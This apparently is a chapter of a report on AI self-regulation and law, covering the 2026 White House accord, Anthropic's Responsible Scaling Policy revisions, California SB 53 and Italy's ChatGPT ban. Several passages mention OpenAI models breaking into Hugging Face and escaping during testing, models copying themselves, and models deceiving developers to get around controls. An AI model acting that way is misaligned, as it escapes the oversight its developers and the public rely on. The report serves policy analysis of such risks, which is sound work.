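*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists the order among the existing requirements to share information before training. Developers had no such duty in January 2023. Officials could ask follow-up questions, and wilfully refusing to comply with the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But the order did not give the Commerce Department power to stop a training run or a release, and a company that reported alarming test results had met its duty under this part of the order. Companies also did not have to report the sources of their training data.

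President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, ending the reporting duty after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. Congress had never passed a separate law requiring the reports, so a new president could end the duty on his own.

The revocation did not affect the voluntary commitments of 2023, which remain in effect on paper. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Congress has passed no such rules for AI developers.

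### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration also sought promises from AI companies, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and other developers disclosed similar incidents. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in July 2023, did not sign the 2026 document.

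The accord calls for four layers of control in any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during both training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
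3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This improves on the 2023 list in some ways. It covers training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's models escaped during testing, and it provides for outside verification, which Wang and colleagues had found missing. But the four layers omit the earlier promises on public reports, watermarking and bias, and like the 2023 commitments, they do not address the choice of training data. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may learn less about a model than it would under commitment 6.

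Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball found no enforcement mechanism. When asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but he did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to act on a broken promise. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

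The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One vice-chair is Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and another is Andrew Ferguson. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

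| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping the accord |

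These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The auditor's task is less certain. Each company must hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards, which the company writes itself. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five steps requires a company to publish the findings. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's, the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor are not yet fully defined.

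| | 2023 commitments | 2023 executive order | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | 16 signatories | Any developer above the computing threshold | Six signatories |
| Who can check | Anyone, using what the companies publish | The Commerce Department | An auditor hired by the company |
| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity, possibly an FTC case | A fine or prison for wilful refusal | Bad publicity, possibly an FTC case |
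| Status in December 2026 | In effect on paper | Revoked in January 2025 | First deadlines on 31 December |

### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation can point to its speed. In 2023 seven companies made eight promises that took effect immediately, while Congress has still not passed a comparable law. Even a weak rule may do more good than a strong bill that fails to pass. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change and the lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's own AI task force. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* predicted that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block strict federal legislation, but said both parties might accept a self-regulatory model.

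Voluntary rules are also flexible. In 2023 nobody knew the best way to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the White House text described this as "an open area of scientific inquiry". If Congress had written that summer's methods into law, companies might still be running outdated tests. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, adds that trying a practice voluntarily gives legislators evidence that it will work as a rule. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, offers some support for this. It requires developers to publish safety information about their most powerful new models, much as commitment 6 does, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

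The third argument is about expertise. Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Most civil servants would find it hard, and companies can pay specialists more than an agency can. Companies also sometimes act on what their specialists find. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the accord, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to.

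Some supporters distrust the government more than they trust the companies. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, officials could plausibly use such a regulator to punish companies they dislike. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

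### The case against it

Critics respond that in-house expertise is of limited use when the company profits from ignoring it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* predicts that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, there will be a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners and the rest of society bears the consequences. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

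In the race between Bing and Bard, releasing early paid if a company's gain $G$ exceeded $sH$, its share of the expected harm. Suppose that a rule now forbids the early release, that someone detects a breach with probability $p$, and that the company then loses $L$. Releasing early pays only if

$$G > sH + pL$$

Under the 2023 commitments, a company that broke its promises was unlikely to be caught, because outsiders could see only what companies published, and being caught would have brought little more than embarrassment. The 2026 accord should make breaches more likely to be detected, at least inside the company, because an auditor will examine the controls. It hardly changes the consequences of being caught. It also does little to reassure a company that would be careful if it knew its rivals were, because each auditor reports privately to the company that hired it.

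Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, made a similar point two weeks before the accord. She says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". These tools include standards of measurement, a way to tell outsiders about failed tests, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clear responsibility for doing so. The accord includes the duty to fix problems, but only the company's own directors can enforce it.

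The financial industry's experience shows the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and this works tolerably well. But investors can sue those accountants, and since 2002 a public board has inspected their work and had the power to bar them. AI auditors have no equivalent supervisor. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) also draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

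The arguments about speed and expertise are good reasons to let companies design the tests, especially while the methods are changing, but much weaker reasons to let each company decide in private whether it has passed. By September 2026 some of the companies seemed to agree. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by American stockbrokers, who must join it by law. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it.

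The law professor Zephyr Teachout distrusts the companies' motives for supporting such plans. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she notes that they also asked for immunity from laws against collusion and for a federal override of state AI laws, and argues that these proposals would free AI from ordinary law. Her objection is strongest against the override, which could cancel California's enforceable reporting rules in exchange for a body that does not yet exist. It is weaker against the outside evaluators, since Congress could require them and leave the state laws alone. But Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball.

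## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise to stop, and its revision

Anthropic published the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023. A scaling policy ties stronger safeguards, or a halt, to measured increases in a model's dangerous capabilities. This went further than the White House commitments Anthropic had signed two months earlier, which left release decisions to each company. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026.

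### How the 2023 policy worked

The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and would not have happened without it. Anthropic was concerned that someone might use a model to make a biological weapon or attack computers, or that a model might act against its designers' wishes and copy itself to other machines.

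Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had one set of safeguards for possessing a model and another for deploying it, because thieves could steal and misuse a model even if the company never released it.

| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for holding it | Safeguards for using it |
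|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing dangerous, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Gives some dangerous information, but too unreliably to help much | Security against opportunistic thieves | A usage policy, trained refusals, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself | Security that criminals are unlikely to beat, and that states could beat only at significant expense | Leading experts try to get seriously dangerous help from it and fail |
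| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this before training an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. To check whether a new model had reached ASL-3, testers had to measure what it could do without its refusals, since someone who stole the model could cheaply train those away. A model counted as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1% of its training budget would bring out a dangerous ability. For self-copying, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

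Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with older training methods. A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger early, at one-sixth of the effective compute that worried it. Suppose the real danger begins at $C$. A model that narrowly avoids triggering a test at $C/6$ can grow fourfold before the next one, which takes it to

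$$4 \times \frac{C}{6} = \frac{2}{3}\,C$$

That is still below the danger point and leaves some room to continue training while the testers work. The calculation is sound, but it requires testers to know roughly where $C$ is.

If a test triggered, the policy prescribed what to do:

1. If the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training.
2. If it was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
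3. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a better one, amend the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security was in place.
5. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its parameters, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially independent trustees who choose some of the directors. No outsider could enforce the policy, and the board could amend it after consulting the trust. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was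 imminent.

### OpenAI's version, and what both policies left out

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. A staff Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and the board could reverse their decisions. Anthropic (2026) describes this framework as "broadly similar" to its own.

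Neither policy restricted the data a company could train on. Anthropic held millions of pirated books when it wrote its policy, but none of its safety levels covered them. The policies also did not cover harms like those in the Tessa and My AI cases, because they addressed catastrophes that could kill thousands of people. Anthropic acknowledged that it treated misinformation, bias and privacy as separate work, and that the policy did not alter current uses of Claude. There is a reasonable case for this division, because a test for help with bioweapons has little in common with a test for bad advice to teenagers. But it meant that one of the strictest promises any developer made in 2023 did not affect the products people were complaining about.

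### Looser tests, then stronger safeguards

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy and published the shortcomings it found. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests could have underestimated a model's abilities because they left out basic techniques for improving its performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin because it could not make predictions that precise. It judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The company deserves credit for disclosing the three-day delay, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

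Anthropic then changed the rules to fit what it could do. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, doubled the interval between routine tests to six months and dropped the sixfold margin and the predetermined tests. Instead, Anthropic would have to argue that each model was far enough from the next threshold. It said the three-month deadline had made tests frequent but less thorough, which is plausible. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that this version also widened the emergency clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to regulate.

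In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it had developed a model at the current one. Two months later it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a bioweapons disaster was more likely to begin with many users getting around Claude's refusals than with an employee stealing the model.

That same month, May 2025, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They included classifiers that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed these increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy. The timing supports this account, since the company had publicly committed to strong misuse detection 20 months before needing it. The policy also spread, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies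 with similar frameworks.

### "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026. Pete Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use the same day, but that dispute concerned its usage policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are in the second group, and the policy says of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

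Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as a minimum and added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead despite that danger. Outsiders must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

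The new policy still requires a delay if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model of its own. It also requires one if Anthropic has strong evidence that every leading rival has contained the risk, and Anthropic must then do at least as well. A delay would not let a careless competitor take the lead in either case. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is clear enough.

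After readers asked what remained of the pause, Anthropic added to the policy in April that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. It also gave the trust power to approve outside reviewers. In July, it stopped sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff and required only that at least 200 employees see them, according to that month's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

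### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main reason was a version of the race argument. It said a developer that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would bind all developers by the time it reached the levels that required expensive safeguards, but it wrote that policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

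Measuring risk had also proved harder than expected. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models in response to this uncertainty, as it did in May 2025, but the evidence was too weak to persuade rivals or governments to follow.

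Some of the higher requirements might also be impossible for one company to meet. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that a company has an incentive to decide it has not crossed a threshold when crossing it would mean expensive safeguards or a pause.

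Anthropic's record illustrates both the measurement problem and the incentive. On 10 February 2026, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level AI researcher. If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company acknowledged that ruling out that level of ability had become increasingly difficult and subjective, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

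### The case for keeping the promise

Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. A company has little reason to break such a promise while rivals are careful and the tests are clear. The promise had to hold under competition and uncertainty, and Anthropic knew about both in 2023. Anthropic also dropped the promise before having to keep it, writing in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

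Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, because the company would have had to give up so much, and that it might have pushed governments to act. They think a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic will be evaluating itself. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

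They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the emergency clause already allowed it not to. But the company had let people believe that the promise was firmer than it was, and they thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not honour.

They are probably right about honesty, but Anthropic's reasons do not all support the same conclusion. Uncertain tests are a reason to err on the side of caution, as the company did in May 2025, not to drop the consequence of failing them. The argument about rivals is stronger, but version 2.0 already had an exception for rivals, which Anthropic would have had to invoke publicly and for a particular model. Version 3.0 keeps only part of this constraint, by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily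 on rivals being just as dangerous.

Soon afterwards, in April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, to selected organisations. The scaling policy is unlikely to have been the reason, because version 3.0 had removed its references to cyber operations. In June, Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, which the US Commerce Department ordered suspended within days under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Mythos case is good evidence that a company can restrict a release without having promised to, but weaker evidence that it will do so when the danger is harder to demonstrate than thousands of software flaws.

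### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The index, published in July, was the institute's fourth assessment of leading developers. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, which together covered 37 indicators. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

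| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Small differences in the overall grades mean little, because Anthropic's average score of 2.66 was just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 just short of a C+.

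The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger points. It urged Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Stuart Russell, a panel member, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's policy, which keeps the existing safeguards and leaves open the possibility of a pause. But the policy allows the company to release a model even after publishing a report that the model is dangerous.

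The institute also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Each would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on issues it also campaigns about, so it is not a neutral examiner. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Russell signed, and it publishes the index partly to put "reputational pressure" on companies. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat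 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several prominent panel members share the institute's concerns. The institute keeps each panel member's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks. Meta had published a framework after years of releasing open-weight models, but Mistral had not.

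The grades depend heavily on how strict the panel chose to be. As with the study of the White House promises, a company may also score poorly because it is secretive rather than careless, since the institute had to rely mostly on what companies disclosed. The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable, at least for Anthropic, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies.

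### California makes the framework a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it, called it a blueprint for other states. The act covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

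A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models' parameters. California set a lower bar for catastrophe than Anthropic had in 2023: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The act also imposes these deadlines:

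| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Release of a new frontier model | Publish a summary of its risk assessments by the release date |
| Significant change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Critical safety incident | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
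| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Send the Office a summary of any risk assessments of models used inside the company |

A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. The analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and Encode, a campaign group, among its sponsors. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, later sat on the AI Safety Index panel.

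SB 53 therefore created penalties for breaking promises like those of 2023, but let companies choose what to promise. A developer does not have to include a pause in its framework, and can remove one if it publishes the change and its reasons within a month, so the act would have allowed a rewrite like version 3.0. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

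The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, since most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois SB 315 as another state law on frontier developers.

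California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have filed one or whether the state has followed up. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The law requiring these reports may also face a federal challenge, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

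## Italy's order against ChatGPT: a data regulator steps in

European data protection law lets regulators take services that misuse personal information off the market. Italy's regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, used this power against two American chatbots in early 2023. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not take its product off the market.

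The Garante acted first against Replika, ordering its developer, Luka, on 2 February to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age, and it did not block users who said they were children. Luka could not rely on a contract with children as its legal ground for processing their data, because Italian law does not let a child make such a contract. The Garante suspended the order that June, on conditions.

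### The leak and the emergency order

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the fault lasted about nine hours and affected 1.2% of the subscribers active at the time, including up to 440 in Italy.

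The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives a company 72 hours to report a leak like this. OpenAI met the deadline but told only the Irish regulator, because it was about to set up an Irish subsidiary. It had no office in the EU yet, so it should have told the regulator in every member state with affected users.

The Garante learned of the leak from the press. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an emergency order without waiting for the rest of the board, which approved it nine days later. OpenAI had to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order, on four grounds:

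1. OpenAI had not properly told people, whether or not they used ChatGPT, that it was collecting and using their data.
2. It seemed to have no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
4. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13.

AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) mentioned the leak prominently, but none of the order's four grounds concerned security. The leak drew the Garante's attention to practices in place since ChatGPT's launch.

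The order restricted OpenAI's use of data but did not mention blocking the website. OpenAI blocked it for users in Italy anyway, and Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he thought OpenAI was following all privacy laws, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

On the day the order was announced, Wery (2023) objected in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* that it was rushed and thinly reasoned, and that it ignored the basic questions AI raises for the GDPR. His complaint about the rush had some merit, since the Garante did not send OpenAI its first written questions until 4 April. But the Garante's later investigation confirmed most of its allegations. OpenAI had no age check, had told non-users nothing about training, and could not show that it had settled on a legal basis before launch.

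### Nine conditions

OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April. Six days later the board set nine conditions, listed in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain training to users and non-users | 30 April | Published a new notice |
| Let non-users object to training on their data | 30 April | Put a form online |
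| Correct false personal information, or delete it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| Show users the privacy notice before they sign up | 30 April | Added links |
| Stop citing a contract as the basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interests" instead |
| Let users object to that training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
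| Screen out minors by stated age | 30 April | Refused under-13s; let 13- to 17-year-olds in if they said a parent had agreed |
| Verify ages properly | Plan by 31 May, start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| Run a publicity campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without agreement |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after it went offline there, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Users across Europe could use the opt-out form, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Yoti's checks, which could estimate a user's age from a selfie, covered only Italy.

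OpenAI did not have to retrain its models or delete the data it had already scraped. When someone complained of a false statement, the company tried to correct the model with further training, and if that failed, it blocked the person's details from ChatGPT's answers. It also promised not to train future models on deleted data. A person could therefore stop ChatGPT from repeating something about them without removing what the model had learned.

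The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits regulators with these improvements and with OpenAI's decision to open a European office, and concludes, "None of that would have happened on a voluntary basis." This goes too far, because OpenAI and its lawyers had begun a data protection assessment in January 2023, and the company was already setting up its Irish company when the leak happened. But OpenAI told the Garante that non-users had no way to object until the regulator intervened. Non-users had the least reason to know that OpenAI had their data, so giving them a way to object was probably the order's most useful result.

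### What the ban did to programmers

The sudden ban also gave economists a natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, using a difference-in-differences design:

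$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{after}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as the approach of Easter. The remainder is the effect of the ban, provided that Italian output would otherwise have changed as output elsewhere did.

Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had spent those two days finding a way around the ban and then gone back to work. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled it before the ban, and found a significant rise in Italian interest in tools for getting around internet blocks, measured by Google searches and by use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

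A 50% fall seems too large for the loss of one chatbot, especially as GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, was still available. A larger study by the same two economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), measured the quality as well as the quantity of code written by more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people got around the ban is more convincing than any single estimate of its effect on their productivity.

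Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that during the ban, shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in the least exposed. Four weeks without ChatGPT could hardly have done that much damage to a company's business, so if the ban caused the gap, investors were probably worried about stricter rules to come.

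A ban that many people can evade may still work as a guardrail, because it puts pressure on the company rather than its users. OpenAI lost legal access to a country where it had 1.8 million monthly users, and it met seven conditions in 17 days. Britain's regulator, by contrast, left Snap's My AI running throughout its investigation.

### Can "legitimate interests" justify scraping?

The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interests as its basis for training on users' data. It did not rule on whether either basis could justify training on data scraped from the web.

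Most of the GDPR's six legal grounds are little use to a developer that scrapes the web. It cannot ask for consent from everyone mentioned on billions of pages, and it has no contract with people who have never used its product. That leaves legitimate interests, which has a three-part test:

1. The company is pursuing a lawful and clearly defined interest.
2. It needs the data for that purpose, and nothing less intrusive would work about as well.
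3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

Suppose a man described his divorce on a public forum in 2012 under his own name, and a developer copied the page in 2021 to build a chatbot. The developer easily meets the first part of the test, because building a chatbot is a lawful aim.

OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl. It said it could not exclude all personal information, because a model needs some to learn how language works and to answer questions. This is a good argument for using some text about people, but a weaker one for using this man's name, because a developer can remove names, or skip sites with a lot of personal detail, as OpenAI says it did.

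The third part depends mostly on what the man could reasonably have expected. In 2012 he might have expected strangers to read his post, but he could hardly have expected a company to use it to build a commercial product. A minister whose speech was on the same list would have a much weaker complaint. Safeguards can also tip the balance towards the developer, for example if it stops its model from repeating private details and lets people object before training starts. But the man could not object, because nobody had told him. So the same scrape might be lawful for the speech and unlawful for the forum post, and a developer copying billions of pages cannot easily tell them apart.

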